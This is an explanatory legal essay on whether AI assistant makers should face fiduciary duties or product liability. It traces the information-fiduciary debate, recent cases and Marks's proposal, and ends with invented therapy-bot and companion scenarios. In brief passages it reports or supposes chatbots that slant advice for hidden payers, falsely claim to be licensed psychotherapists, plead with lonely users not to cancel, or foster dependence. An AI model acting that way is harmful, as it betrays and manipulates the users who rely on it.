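# Fiduciary duty or product liability as the legal model for AI assistants

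## What are the two legal models, and what does each ask of a company?

Fiduciary duty and product liability are two branches of private law under which a person can sue someone who has wronged them. Scholars, legislators and litigants have turned to both to hold companies responsible for AI assistants, the general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that people consult or instruct in ordinary language. Fiduciary duty applies when, for example, a financial adviser recommends a fund and takes a secret commission from the fund's manager. The client has a complaint even if the fund does well, because the adviser betrayed a relationship of trust. Product liability applies when, for example, a ladder collapses under a man painting his house. He has a complaint because the ladder was dangerous, even though he never met its maker.

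An AI assistant resembles both an adviser and a product. People confide in it and follow its advice, but a company designed it once and distributes it to millions. The choice of legal model affects what an injured user has to prove and what the company has to pay.

Most of the relevant law is American, and state judges made much of it, so the rules vary by state. Lawyers use the Restatements as a guide. These are summaries of case law written and revised by the American Law Institute, a private organization of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts don't have to follow them.

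### Fiduciary duty

A fiduciary is someone who is entrusted with power over another person's interests and has a legal duty to put those interests first. Trustees, lawyers and American investment advisers are standard examples. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, published its interpretation of investment advisers' duty to clients in the Federal Register (2019).

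Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, writes on his site TeachPrivacy that courts can recognise new fiduciary relationships, and that the common concern is unequal power. One person relies on another's good faith, entrusts them with money, secrets or decisions, and then can't easily check what they do with them. Because courts can add new relationships, the law professor Jack Balkin could propose treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", and others can ask whether the makers of AI assistants should be treated as fiduciaries too.

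A fiduciary's central duty is loyalty. A fiduciary may not profit at the beneficiary's expense or act under a conflict of interest that the beneficiary has not authorised. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives an example that shows why the duty has to be so broad. At 3 p.m. a manager hands an employee an urgent document and says only that it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The employee picks a courier that charges $150 over rivals that charge $100 and $75. Given the urgency and the lack of instructions, that choice was probably within the employee's authority. Nobody can spell out every such choice in advance, so the duty of loyalty requires the employee to act for the manager's benefit wherever the instructions leave a choice open. If the courier had been paying the employee a kickback, choosing it at the same price would have breached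 that duty.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, list other duties besides loyalty from the Restatement (Third) of Agency. The duty of care requires the diligence and competence normal for someone in that position. The duty of confidentiality forbids disclosing or reusing the beneficiary's information without permission, and the duty of disclosure requires telling the beneficiary facts that matter to the job. Care is separate from loyalty. An incompetent adviser may still be loyal, and a motorist owes other road users reasonable care but no loyalty.

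A fiduciary may have a conflict of interest if the beneficiary gives informed consent, meaning they know the material facts and agree. The SEC interprets the law as requiring an investment adviser to either eliminate a conflict or disclose it fully and fairly. A clause deep in a website's terms is unlikely to meet that standard. Solove thinks companies' privacy notices rarely come near what a fiduciary would have to disclose.

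The classic statement of the standard comes from *Meinhard v Salmon* (1928), a dispute over Manhattan property. In 1902 Walter Salmon took a twenty-year lease of the Hotel Bristol. Morton Meinhard put up half the money to rebuild and run it in return for a share of the profits, and Salmon managed the building. With less than four months left on the lease, the landowner offered Salmon a new and much larger one, covering the hotel site and the lots around it. Salmon took it through his own company and told Meinhard nothing. The Court of Appeals of New York held Salmon to a stricter standard than the morals of the marketplace: "Not honesty alone, but the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive". The judges accepted that he had very likely acted in good faith, and they refused to guess whether Meinhard would have won the lease in a fair contest. But Salmon owed Meinhard the chance to compete,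 and because he had withheld it, the court gave Meinhard half of the new lease, less one share that left Salmon in control.

The standard is strict, but it has limits. The majority assumed that Salmon could have kept for himself an offer on a distant building, since it would have been unrelated to the venture. Judge Andrews, dissenting, argued that courts apply the rigid rule to trustees and guardians but look more closely at the circumstances when the parties are partners or co-owners. By the same reasoning, an AI company might owe a duty of loyalty for only some of what its assistant does.

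Fiduciary law also offers disgorgement, an unusual remedy that takes away the wrongdoer's gain instead of compensating the victim's loss as ordinary damages do. Roland Tarnowski hired James Resop to investigate and negotiate the purchase of a route of coin-operated music machines. Resop vouched for 75 locations after inspecting five. There were at most 47, and the sellers had paid him a secret commission of $2,000. Tarnowski cancelled the purchase, recovered $9,500 from the sellers, and then sued Resop too. In *Tarnowski v. Resop* (1952), Justice Knutson wrote for the Supreme Court of Minnesota that the commission belonged to Tarnowski regardless of what he had recovered from the sellers, and would have even if the deal had made him money. Tarnowski could also claim damages for the losses Resop's conduct caused, including his legal fees in the suit against the sellers.

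The US Supreme Court confirmed the principle behind this remedy in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a case about penny-stock fraud. The SEC sought more than $4.1 million in disgorgement, and the justices held unanimously that it did not have to prove that investors had lost anything. They drew on old cases in equity, the branch of law from which fiduciary remedies also come. In one, a man who ran tours of a cave that lay partly under his neighbour's land had to hand over a third of the profits, although the neighbour could not reach the cave. *Sripetch* is not a fiduciary case, and the remedy covers only net profits and requires that the defendant violated some legally protected interest of the victim. That last requirement is the hard one for the user of an AI assistant to meet, because the company can keep its profit from a tilted recommendation unless it owed the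 user loyalty or broke some other rule.

### Product liability

Product liability starts with the product sold. The great majority of states adopted the older rule, section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965). CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a torts casebook chapter, reprints the text. A business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user is liable for the physical harm that results. The seller is liable even if it took all possible care, and even if the injured person bought nothing from it.

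The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, replaced section 402A with a scheme of three defects, each with its own standard. The ladder illustrates them:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as one ladder that left the factory with a cracked rung.
- A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so that every ladder of that model tips too easily.
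- A failure to warn is a missing or inadequate warning or instruction, such as a ladder with no stated weight limit.

A design defect is harder to identify than a manufacturing defect such as a cracked rung, because the product is exactly what its maker intended. Courts use two main tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The Supreme Court of California adopted this wording in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). A ladder that buckles under an adult of normal weight fails the test, and a jury would need little expert help to reach that conclusion. The test gives less guidance when people have no settled idea of how safe a product should be, as is often the case with new technology.

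Under the risk-utility test, which the California court called "risk-benefit", a design is defective if its benefits do not outweigh its inherent danger. The Third Restatement has a stricter version, which requires a "reasonable alternative design". This is a feasible, safer design that would have reduced foreseeable risks, and whose omission makes the product not reasonably safe. For example, the ladder could have had a wider base that added little to its weight and price. The change was controversial, according to the CALI chapter, because it appears to make the injured person prove that such an alternative existed. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declined to adopt the Third Restatement in *Tincher v. Omega Flex*. In California, either the consumer expectations test or the risk-benefit test can establish a defect, according to the notes in Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, a standard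 jury instruction. A design can therefore fail the consumer expectations test even when its benefits outweigh its risks.

Lawyers call this liability strict because the injured person need not prove carelessness. The jury in a negligence case judges the maker's conduct, such as how it tested the ladder and responded to complaints, while the jury in a strict liability case judges the ladder itself. The difference is clearest for manufacturing defects, where the maker is liable for a cracked rung however careful its factory was. It is smaller for design and warnings, where liability depends on "foreseeable" risks and "reasonable" alternatives. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, observe that the design inquiry can look much like negligence. They add that harm from a service usually leads to a negligence claim, and that software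 has features of both products and services, so companies have good reason to dispute whether an AI assistant is a product at all.

Whether or not liability is strict, the plaintiff must show harm and causation. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, a 2007 Texas case in the CALI chapter, Tiburicio Ledesma's nearly new pickup truck hit two parked cars, and its rear axle assembly came apart. Ledesma argued that the axle had failed and caused the crash, while Ford argued that the crash had broken the axle. A jury awarded $215,380, but the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jurors that a manufacturing defect must be a departure from the maker's specifications. The court stressed that a product's failure does not by itself prove a defect.

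Under both Restatements, the harm must also be an injury to people or property. Booking an overpriced hotel room on an assistant's biased advice causes no such injury.

### Who would owe the duty

Under both models, the people and companies around an AI system must bear liability, because the software itself cannot hold a legal duty. Cheong and colleagues point out that an AI system has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so a judgment against it would not deter harm or compensate anyone. Dalton Powell writes that in agency law only a person can be a principal or an agent, and that the current Restatement treats computer programs as mere instruments of the person using them.

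Several companies may be involved in one AI assistant. The developer trains or designs the AI system, the deployer offers it to the public, and the user consults or instructs it. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT. A travel firm that licenses a model and puts its own name and instructions on a booking assistant is only a deployer.

Cheong and colleagues see this layering as a serious obstacle to the fiduciary model. Agency law assumes one person acting for another, but model trainers, hosts, application developers, tool suppliers and the user all shape an AI agent's behaviour. Users have no contract with most of these parties and cannot inspect their instructions. If the travel firm's assistant favours hotels that pay for it, a user may struggle to show which party was disloyal.

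Product liability works better for long supply chains. Gabison and Xian explain that an injured person can claim against anyone in the chain. They also set out an economic argument for leaving the loss with AI providers: users struggle to spot defects and often cannot fix them, so providers can prevent accidents more cheaply. Providers object that they cannot anticipate how people will deploy a general system, and so face risks they cannot quantify.

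Deployers have had little success in denying responsibility for their software. Desai and Riedl recount *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument. The case was a small claim about a wrong price and did not involve loyalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts a similar outcome for more autonomous systems. If a government department has configured an AI agent, given it credentials and presented it to citizens as acting for the department, a court would probably treat the agent as the department's instrument and hold the department responsible for the agent's actions.

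The word "agent" has two meanings here. An AI agent is an AI assistant that takes actions, such as buying or booking. A legal agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. By agreeing, the agent takes on fiduciary duties to the principal. Software cannot agree, so Desai and Riedl conclude that equating AI agents with human agents is a mistake. Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for describing the problems of AI agents, but doubts that the usual solutions (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

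Desai and Riedl would use agency law as a specification for engineers, who can build software that must report to the user and has little room to disobey. Cheong and colleagues are less hopeful about the reporting because they think AI agents lack the introspective access that honest disclosure requires.

A company may be a fiduciary even if its AI assistant is not a legal agent. A firm that runs a booking assistant, for example, may hold real power over a customer who trusts it, and a court would examine that relationship. Product liability requires no such relationship, but the customer would need a defect and an injury. The American rules compare in outline as follows.

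| | Fiduciary duty | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One party accepts entrusted power over another's interests | A business sells or distributes a defective product |
| Standard | Loyalty, care and confidentiality; no conflict of interest without informed consent | The product matches its design, the design is reasonably safe, and the warnings are adequate |
| Who is protected | The beneficiary of the relationship | People whom the defect injures, with or without a contract |
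| Proof required | The relationship and the breach; loss only where the claim is for damages | Defect, harm and causation; no proof of carelessness under strict liability |
| Remedy | Disgorgement of profit, a share in property wrongly taken, damages | Damages for injury to people or property |

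## What did the "information fiduciary" debate establish, and why did the idea not become law?

For several years before AI assistants became common, lawyers argued over whether Facebook and Google owe their users fiduciary duties, and much of the argument about AI companies reuses their claims and objections. Ian Kerr, a Canadian law professor, raised the possibility of such duties in 2001, and in 2004 Daniel Solove proposed them for companies that hold personal data. The version that reached Congress came from Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale. He outlined it in a 2014 blog post, *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, and developed it in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), which the UC Davis Law Review published in 2016.

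### Balkin's argument

Balkin starts from what doctors and lawyers have in common. Their clients lack the training to judge the work and can't watch it being done. Clients also have to reveal sensitive information to get help, and the professionals encourage them to. Clients therefore have to trust the professional not to misuse that information, and the law backs that trust with special duties. Balkin calls anyone who has such duties an information fiduciary.

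He then argues that many online companies are in a similar position. They ask for trust and keep their operations secret, and their users can't understand or monitor what will happen to the data. Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society*, describes this as a gap in transparency, in which the company can see its users but they can't see it. Contracts don't close the gap, because a company can often change the terms of service that define what it owes users, whereas a fiduciary duty would apply even without a promise.

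Under Balkin's proposal in *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain*, companies would owe duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. The duties would also "run with the data", so a company could share data only with others who accepted the same duties. His example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Aleksandr Kogan, a data scientist working for the firm, used a personality quiz to collect data from 300,000 Facebook users and from their friends, an estimated 87 million people. The firm built psychological profiles from the data to target political advertisements. In Balkin's view, Facebook breached all three duties because it didn't vet or audit its partners properly, gave them data without making them protect it, and let them manipulate its users for profit.

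Balkin thinks that companies like Facebook owe their users narrower duties than doctors owe patients, for three reasons. Online companies fund free services by making money from data, which doctors don't. They also want people to post in public as much as possible, even if some users later regret it. And people expect a doctor to warn them about health risks, but they expect nothing so comprehensive from a search engine. The central duty that remains is not to act like a con artist, who wins people's trust to get information and then uses that information against them. Using people's data to addict or manipulate them breaches this duty. Targeted advertising by itself doesn't, although Balkin concedes that it creates a perpetual conflict of interest.

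### Why free speech mattered

Much of the theory's appeal was constitutional. The First Amendment limits the American government's power to regulate speech, and companies can use it to challenge privacy laws. They argue that data is information and information is speech, so a law restricting what they collect, analyse or sell restricts their speech.

Balkin answers that a lawyer who publishes a client's secret can't escape liability by pleading free speech, even though a stranger who was told the same secret would be free to publish it. Communications between a fiduciary and a client are not part of public discourse, so the state has more room to regulate them. If Facebook is also a fiduciary, the state can restrict what it does with its users' data for the same reason. Balkin would also generally require the police to get a warrant for information held by an information fiduciary. Under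 the "third-party doctrine", they can often obtain information without one once a person has given it to a company.

The theory met almost no academic opposition until Khan and Pozen (2019) rejected it in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. Lina Khan later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen teaches constitutional law at Columbia. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Pozen called the free-speech benefit "a First Amendment fantasy". He pointed to *National Institute of Family & Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. He added that the cases most helpful to Balkin stress a close personal relationship, which Facebook doesn't have with its billions of users.

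Balkin offered a second route in "The Fiduciary Model of Privacy", his reply to the critics, whose abstract appears in *Fiduciaries* (2020). Federal law gives platforms broad immunity from liability for what their users post. Balkin argues that the First Amendment doesn't require all of this immunity, so the government can treat the rest as a subsidy and demand fiduciary duties in exchange. This avoids the dispute over professional speech, but it gives the government less leverage over an AI company, because an AI assistant generates its own answers, which the immunity for other people's posts may not cover.

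### The grand bargain

Balkin expected legislatures and courts to have trouble deciding which of the many kinds of online service are fiduciaries. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, suggested letting companies volunteer. *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* (Balkin and Zittrain, 2016) proposed a federal statute that would let them do so. A company that signed up would guarantee the security of users' data and disclose any breaches. It would also promise not to use the data to discriminate unfairly or abuse users' trust, and to share it only with companies that had agreed to similar rules. In return, federal law would override a wide range of state and local privacy laws. Companies that declined would be no worse off than before.

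The model for the offer was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects online services from many copyright claims if they follow set procedures. *A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital Privacy* (2016), Balkin's blog post about the essay, extended the offer to companies that use algorithms in finance, marketing and hiring.

Pozen (2019), in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, acknowledged that the idea had attracted lawmakers from both parties and that Mark Zuckerberg sounded supportive, but he took Zuckerberg's interest as a warning. He thought the public would lose because the federal scheme would displace much of existing state law in return for a promise not to cheat people. State attorneys general were already enforcing laws against unfair and deceptive practices, and California had passed a sweeping privacy statute.

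### Can a company serve both shareholders and users?

Khan and Pozen's best-known objection is that the interests of Facebook's shareholders often conflict with those of its users. Facebook is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law expects directors to pursue shareholders' interests. Compulsive use, inflammatory posts and weak privacy all help Facebook sell advertising, Khan and Pozen argue, so directors who made the site less addictive would be helping users at shareholders' expense.

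Khan and Pozen considered four ways to reconcile the two duties. Directors could put users first, but Khan and Pozen thought Delaware law forbade it. Directors could treat users well because trust is profitable in the long run, but Facebook's board had shown no sign of believing this. Legislators could rewrite corporate law, which Balkin and Zittrain had not proposed. Or the duty to users could give way whenever it seriously threatened the company's value, in which case Khan and Pozen couldn't see what it would achieve.

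Andrew Tuch, a corporate law scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, published the most detailed reply, *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, in 2021. He argues that Khan and Pozen confused a company with its directors. Directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. Under Balkin's proposal, the company itself would owe duties to users, so neither would have two sets of fiduciary duties. Financial firms already work this way. BlackRock, which managed $8.68 trillion for its customers at the end of 2020, owes them fiduciary duties, although its directors answer to shareholders.

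Tuch also thinks directors would run little risk in practice. Courts rarely second-guess business decisions made in good faith. Outside corporate takeovers, he finds only one case in which a court faulted directors for failing to maximise shareholder value, *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), where Henry Ford had testified that his company existed to do good for everyone and "incidentally to make money". Above all, directors must keep the company within the law even when breaking it would be profitable, so if a statute required Facebook to be loyal to its users, Delaware law would require its directors to comply.

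Tuch's reply works if the duty is compulsory and clear. A vague duty would leave directors with lawful choices, and Pozen expects them to choose in shareholders' favour. The grand bargain is especially vulnerable to this because directors would decide whether the company joined at all. Balkin's own position is not entirely settled. Khan and Pozen wrote that he assumed in conversation that directors' duties would have to be curtailed, but in his 2020 reply he calls the two sets of duties fully consistent.

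### Can an advertising business be loyal?

The conflict of interest would remain even if corporate law posed no obstacle. In an online symposium on their article, Khan and Pozen argued that because advertisers pay Facebook and users don't, the company would have little economic reason to put users first unless it gave up advertising based on people's behaviour. Balkin had ruled out a ban on such advertising.

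Tuch answers that the temptation to exploit people is often the reason for imposing a fiduciary duty. He adds that if a strict duty forced Facebook to give up some income, Khan and Pozen should welcome the result. Balkin's emphasis also changed. In 2018 he wanted to limit how companies made money from users while keeping targeted advertising legal, but in 2020 he wrote that the fiduciary model would "transform existing business models".

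Khan and Pozen found a weakness in how advocates presented the information fiduciary idea. Zittrain had promoted it as a way to protect people without "heavy-handed government intervention". But a duty that Facebook would volunteer for would probably leave its advertising business alone, and a duty strict enough to change that business would be the kind of intervention he had hoped to avoid.

### How good is the comparison with professionals?

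Khan and Pozen conclude that Facebook chose to require users' data in exchange for access, whereas a doctor needs to know a patient's symptoms to provide treatment. Facebook could give people access to a communications network without tracking them across the internet. They also point out that Facebook doesn't apply professional judgement to each user's problem. Clients normally understand and approve the main terms of a fiduciary relationship, but surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know that it collected data to classify their interests and traits.

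Balkin agrees that consent doesn't work here. People can't judge the value of what they give up, because harmless-looking details become revealing once a company combines them with others. He concludes that companies should owe good faith whatever their privacy policies say, and he criticises the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation for relying too heavily on consent. But this makes his tolerance of advertising harder to defend, because an ordinary fiduciary needs informed consent to keep a conflict of interest. If users can't give that consent, Facebook's perpetual conflict is allowed only because Balkin has relaxed the ordinary rule.

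Tuch thinks financial conglomerates are a better comparison than doctors, because they also serve many customers under strong temptations to favour themselves. Solove instead replied on TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen took the idea "far too literally", since he had wanted to borrow concepts from fiduciary law and adapt them to privacy. That answer should satisfy a legislator, who can borrow whatever parts of fiduciary law seem useful, but a judge would have to explain why a particular defendant belongs among the people who already owe such duties.

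### Would it displace stronger reforms?

Khan and Pozen also feared that the fiduciary model would "cannibalize rather than complement" other reforms. They blamed most of the harm on Facebook's market dominance and business model, and thought portraying the company as a loyal caretaker of data would make it harder to attack either. They preferred to treat large platforms as public infrastructure, with rules against discrimination and limits on the lines of business one company may enter. They would treat data collection like pollution, through measures such as taxes on collection and liability for data "spills".

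Balkin had already argued in 2018 that the two approaches were compatible. Fiduciary duties don't depend on a company's size, and a dozen smaller Facebooks would still need restraining if they all harvested data. In 2020 he added that competition policy alone might make some threats to privacy worse. Besides fiduciary duties, he wanted companies to be required to let other applications connect to their services, provided those applications accepted the same duties, and to let regulators inspect their algorithms.

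Pozen accepts that legislators could combine the reforms but doubts that they would. This political prediction remains untested because Congress never enacted the fiduciary model.

### A statutory duty of loyalty, and the bills that failed

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), the law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed writing a duty of loyalty directly into privacy law, which a legislature could do without settling whether Facebook resembles a doctor. To prevent self-dealing, the duty would bar companies that people trust with their data and online experiences from processing data or designing digital tools in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. It would extend only as far as people had exposed themselves to the company. A map application, for example, would owe loyalty in handling a driver's location and choosing the route, but it would not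 have to look after the driver's finances.

Because the duty also covers design, it is broader than a rule about data. If the map application sent drivers past a restaurant that had paid for the detour, it could breach the duty without disclosing anything about them. The drawback is that it is unclear what counts as a person's best interests. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* records complaints that loyalty proposals are vague and that duties modelled on relationships won't work at the scale of a platform.

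Harold Feld likewise saw Balkin's work mainly as a guide for legislators. In the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties*, he noted that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law, which judges make case by case.

In December 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced the Data Care Act, which would have made online service providers fiduciaries for their users. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later, and reintroduced versions did not pass. The New York Privacy Act, a 2019 state bill containing similar duties, also failed.

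The idea may have failed to become law for several reasons. Tuch reports that scholars broadly accepted Khan and Pozen's critique and that it led some advocates to qualify their support. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* points to the push for deregulation in Washington, which would obstruct a national privacy law of any design. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that platforms were the wrong target because they lack the defined purpose, delegation and trust-based vulnerability that fiduciary law requires. The failure of the bills doesn't show which of these reasons mattered most, or whether the duty would have worked.

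### From holding data to giving advice

As early as 2016, Balkin argued in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* that the operators of robots, algorithms and AI agents are information fiduciaries towards their users. He warned against imagining a little person inside the machine with good or bad intentions, and wanted the law to bind the people and companies behind it.

Solove argued for the idea again in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic launched features that analyse a person's medical records and give personalised advice. On TeachPrivacy, he endorses a remark by Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke: "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." Doctors and therapists also need training and a licence, while AI companies can offer similar help without either. Solove wants the law to treat technology companies as information fiduciaries, especially when people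 use AI for healthcare or therapy.

He would extend liability to outsiders who induce a breach. In *Hammonds v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co.* (1965), a federal court in Ohio held an insurance company liable for inducing a doctor to betray a patient's confidence. If AI companies were fiduciaries, the same principle could make a drug maker liable for paying one of them to slant its assistant's medical advice.

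Most of the legal argument in Solove's post comes from his earlier writing about personal data. An AI assistant does more than hold data, so some of the old objections to information fiduciaries are weaker for assistants. A person who asks an assistant about a medical problem has to describe it to get help, as they would with a doctor. The assistant also responds to that person's particular circumstances, which Facebook's network did not do. Many users pay a subscription, so advertisers need not be the only source of income. But payment doesn't guarantee loyalty. Tarnowski hired Resop to act for him, and Resop still took a secret commission from the sellers.

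The duties would also have to include a duty of care that covers the advice itself. Suppose an assistant tells a man having a heart attack that his chest pain is nothing to worry about. Rules about data and a ban on self-dealing would not help him if the company kept his information confidential and gained nothing from the mistake. Balkin kept the duty of care narrow for platforms because people don't expect a search engine to look after their health. That reasoning is much less persuasive for a service that invites people to upload their medical records.

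A duty covering advice also raises a harder free speech problem than a privacy law does, because it controls what a company tells users rather than what it does with information they have given it. Balkin's theory covers both, since he places a professional's advice outside public discourse along with the client's secrets. But the Supreme Court has refused to create a separate category for professional speech, and that refusal matters most for advice. Courts also haven't settled whether an assistant's answers count as the company's speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge declined, early in the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

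## Could courts already treat AI companies as fiduciaries?

Congress never enacted Balkin's proposal, but judges can find that someone is a fiduciary without a statute. Some relationships, such as lawyer and client or trustee and beneficiary, carry fiduciary duties automatically, while for others a court examines the facts. In TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*, Solove quotes *Mobil Oil Corp. v. Rubenfeld* (1972), in which a New York court described a fiduciary relationship as one where a person relies on the integrity and fidelity of another, and neither may "take selfish advantage" of that trust. Solove also cites Ethan Leib, a law professor who has argued that even friends can be fiduciaries.

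For trust to create a fiduciary duty, the person who receives it normally has to invite or accept it, so a court looks closely at what that person said and did. A stranger on a train doesn't become your fiduciary just because you tell him your secrets. A bank that lends money to a farmer is usually just a lender. But if its manager has spent years telling the farmer how to run his affairs and urging him to rely on the bank's advice, a court may find that the bank owes him fiduciary duties. Those duties also vary with the relationship, so a court could hold an AI company to some of a doctor's duties without treating it as a doctor.

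### Marks's argument that courts can act now

In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks argues that this case-by-case method is adequate for AI and that courts can start using it without new legislation. He thinks platforms were a poor fit because someone who opens Facebook usually isn't giving the company a defined task or delegating a decision to it. Someone who opens an app that its maker sells as a therapist has a purpose, follows the app's lead and is vulnerable if the advice is bad. Companies now routinely market AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, and Marks argues that these systems foster the features of a fiduciary relationship that platforms lacked.

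He would have a court look at how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. The companion app Replika is an example of the marketing he has in mind. Its website opens by calling it "The AI companion who cares", according to Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026). On self-presentation, the mother who brought the *Garcia* case after her son's suicide alleged that Character.AI had programmed its chatbots to represent themselves as, among other things, "a licensed psychotherapist", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

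Self-presentation is the newest of the four factors, because no earlier product could claim to be a doctor. Marks argues that an AI system can create a fiduciary duty through what it says and the trust it gains, and that the deployer then owes that duty. A company might object that it never authorised the statements, but Air Canada lost with a similar argument in the dispute over its chatbot's discount.

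Marks describes a spectrum of AI systems and doesn't think every AI company is a fiduciary. At one end are systems that companies deliberately market for roles that fiduciaries traditionally fill. At the other are systems that were never presented as having authority, although users treat them as if they did. At any point on the spectrum, a deployer owes duties only within the scope of what its system undertook to do, and only to the people in that relationship, without becoming the user's doctor or lawyer.

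Within that scope, Marks proposes three duties. Loyalty would forbid self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance. Care would require competence, which a court would measure by the system's intended purpose and its capabilities. Confidentiality would stop the company from disclosing or making money from what users reveal, unless they had authorised it.

Marks also argues that a company shouldn't be able to disclaim these duties in boilerplate terms of service, since it would profit from users' trust without accepting responsibility for it. That fits the ordinary rule that a beneficiary must give informed consent to a conflict of interest. But a disclaimer can also affect whether a duty arises at all, because Marks's test depends on what users can reasonably expect. If a chatbot says plainly and repeatedly that it isn't a therapist, a judge could conclude that the user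 had no good reason to treat it as one. A disclaimer that users read during the conversation should count for much more than one in the terms of service, but it shouldn't protect the company much if the chatbot then conducts a therapy session.

### Standards for software without intentions

Marks builds on *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), an essay by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin. They note that liability often depends on what someone intended. AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so a company that replaced its staff with software might escape liability. To prevent this, Ayres and Balkin suggest that courts could either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ignore intention and hold the people behind the program to an objective standard, such as reasonable care.

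They argue that the usual reason for asking about a person's state of mind doesn't apply to software. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats online had understood their effect on others. The justices feared that people would otherwise censor themselves. A program has no liberty to protect and can't censor itself out of fear of a lawsuit.

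The objective standard is higher for jobs that demand more care. Ayres and Balkin write that a company using AI to perform fiduciary functions must give its clients "the highest care", and must train and maintain the program accordingly. They argue that people should not be able to reduce their duty by substituting an AI agent for a human one. This is persuasive when a human used to do the work. If a wealth manager replaces its advisers with a chatbot, its clients should keep the rights they had before. The argument is less helpful with ChatGPT, because OpenAI never employed human therapists for the software to replace. Marks makes the related criticism that Ayres and Balkin assume some AI systems perform fiduciary functions without explaining how a court would identify them.

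Ayres and Balkin draw on product liability as well as fiduciary law. When a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they compare the model to a defectively designed product. They would require its designers to test it, filter harmful output and warn users.

Jacob Erickson, a researcher at Vassar College, uses design to answer the question that Ayres and Balkin leave open. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), he argues that a company takes on an adviser's responsibilities when it makes a conversational system seem human and lets it act as an adviser. For example, if payday lenders had funded the platform, the assistant would have to disclose this to a user who asked about small-business loans. The assistant could decline to answer if a conflict threatened the user's well-being seriously enough. The company also couldn't prolong conversations at the expense of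 a user's mental health. Erickson would still let an assistant give information about vaping, with a warning, because he sees a fiduciary as an adviser and not a moral authority.

Erickson's test covers more systems than Marks's because most popular assistants converse in a human style and give advice. But he accepts that fiduciary duty "does not currently extend to conversational AI". He recommends what designers and lawmakers should do, while Marks argues that judges already have the authority to treat AI companies as fiduciaries.

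### Three invented systems

Marks's four factors are easier to assess when a court has facts to apply them to. The systems in this table are invented.

| | Therapy bot | General chatbot | Coding tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | "Your own therapist, day or night" | Help with any task | Faster software development |
| Design | Guided sessions and a mood diary | Open conversation, with memory of past chats | Runs inside a code editor |
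| Self-presentation | Calls itself the user's therapist | Sympathetic, but says it isn't a counsellor | Lists the files it has changed |
| Reliance | The user has stopped seeing a human therapist | A widow talks to it every night about her husband | An engineer tests its code before using it |

The therapy bot's company is the strongest candidate. It chose a role that fiduciaries traditionally fill, and the user gave up a human therapist as a result. Under Marks's duties, the company couldn't take commission on supplements the bot recommended, or have the bot plead with a lonely user not to cancel the subscription. The bot would need to be competent at what the company built it for, which would presumably include recognising that a user was in danger of suicide. It wouldn't need to be competent at prescribing drugs. If the user asked about mortgages, the company would probably owe no fiduciary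 duty over the answer, because it never undertook to give financial advice.

The widow's case is harder. On the first night, she asks a general tool a question, and any authority it has over her comes from her own assumptions. After six months, the chatbot remembers her husband's name and asks how she slept. If it also tells her that it understands her better than her friends do, the way it presents itself has changed. A court might then find that the company owed her a duty not to exploit her dependence, but owed no such duty to millions of people who used the same chatbot for recipes. The company would have trouble knowing in advance which users it owed the duty to. It could protect itself by designing the chatbot not to encourage dependence in anyone, which may be the most useful effect of such a ruling.

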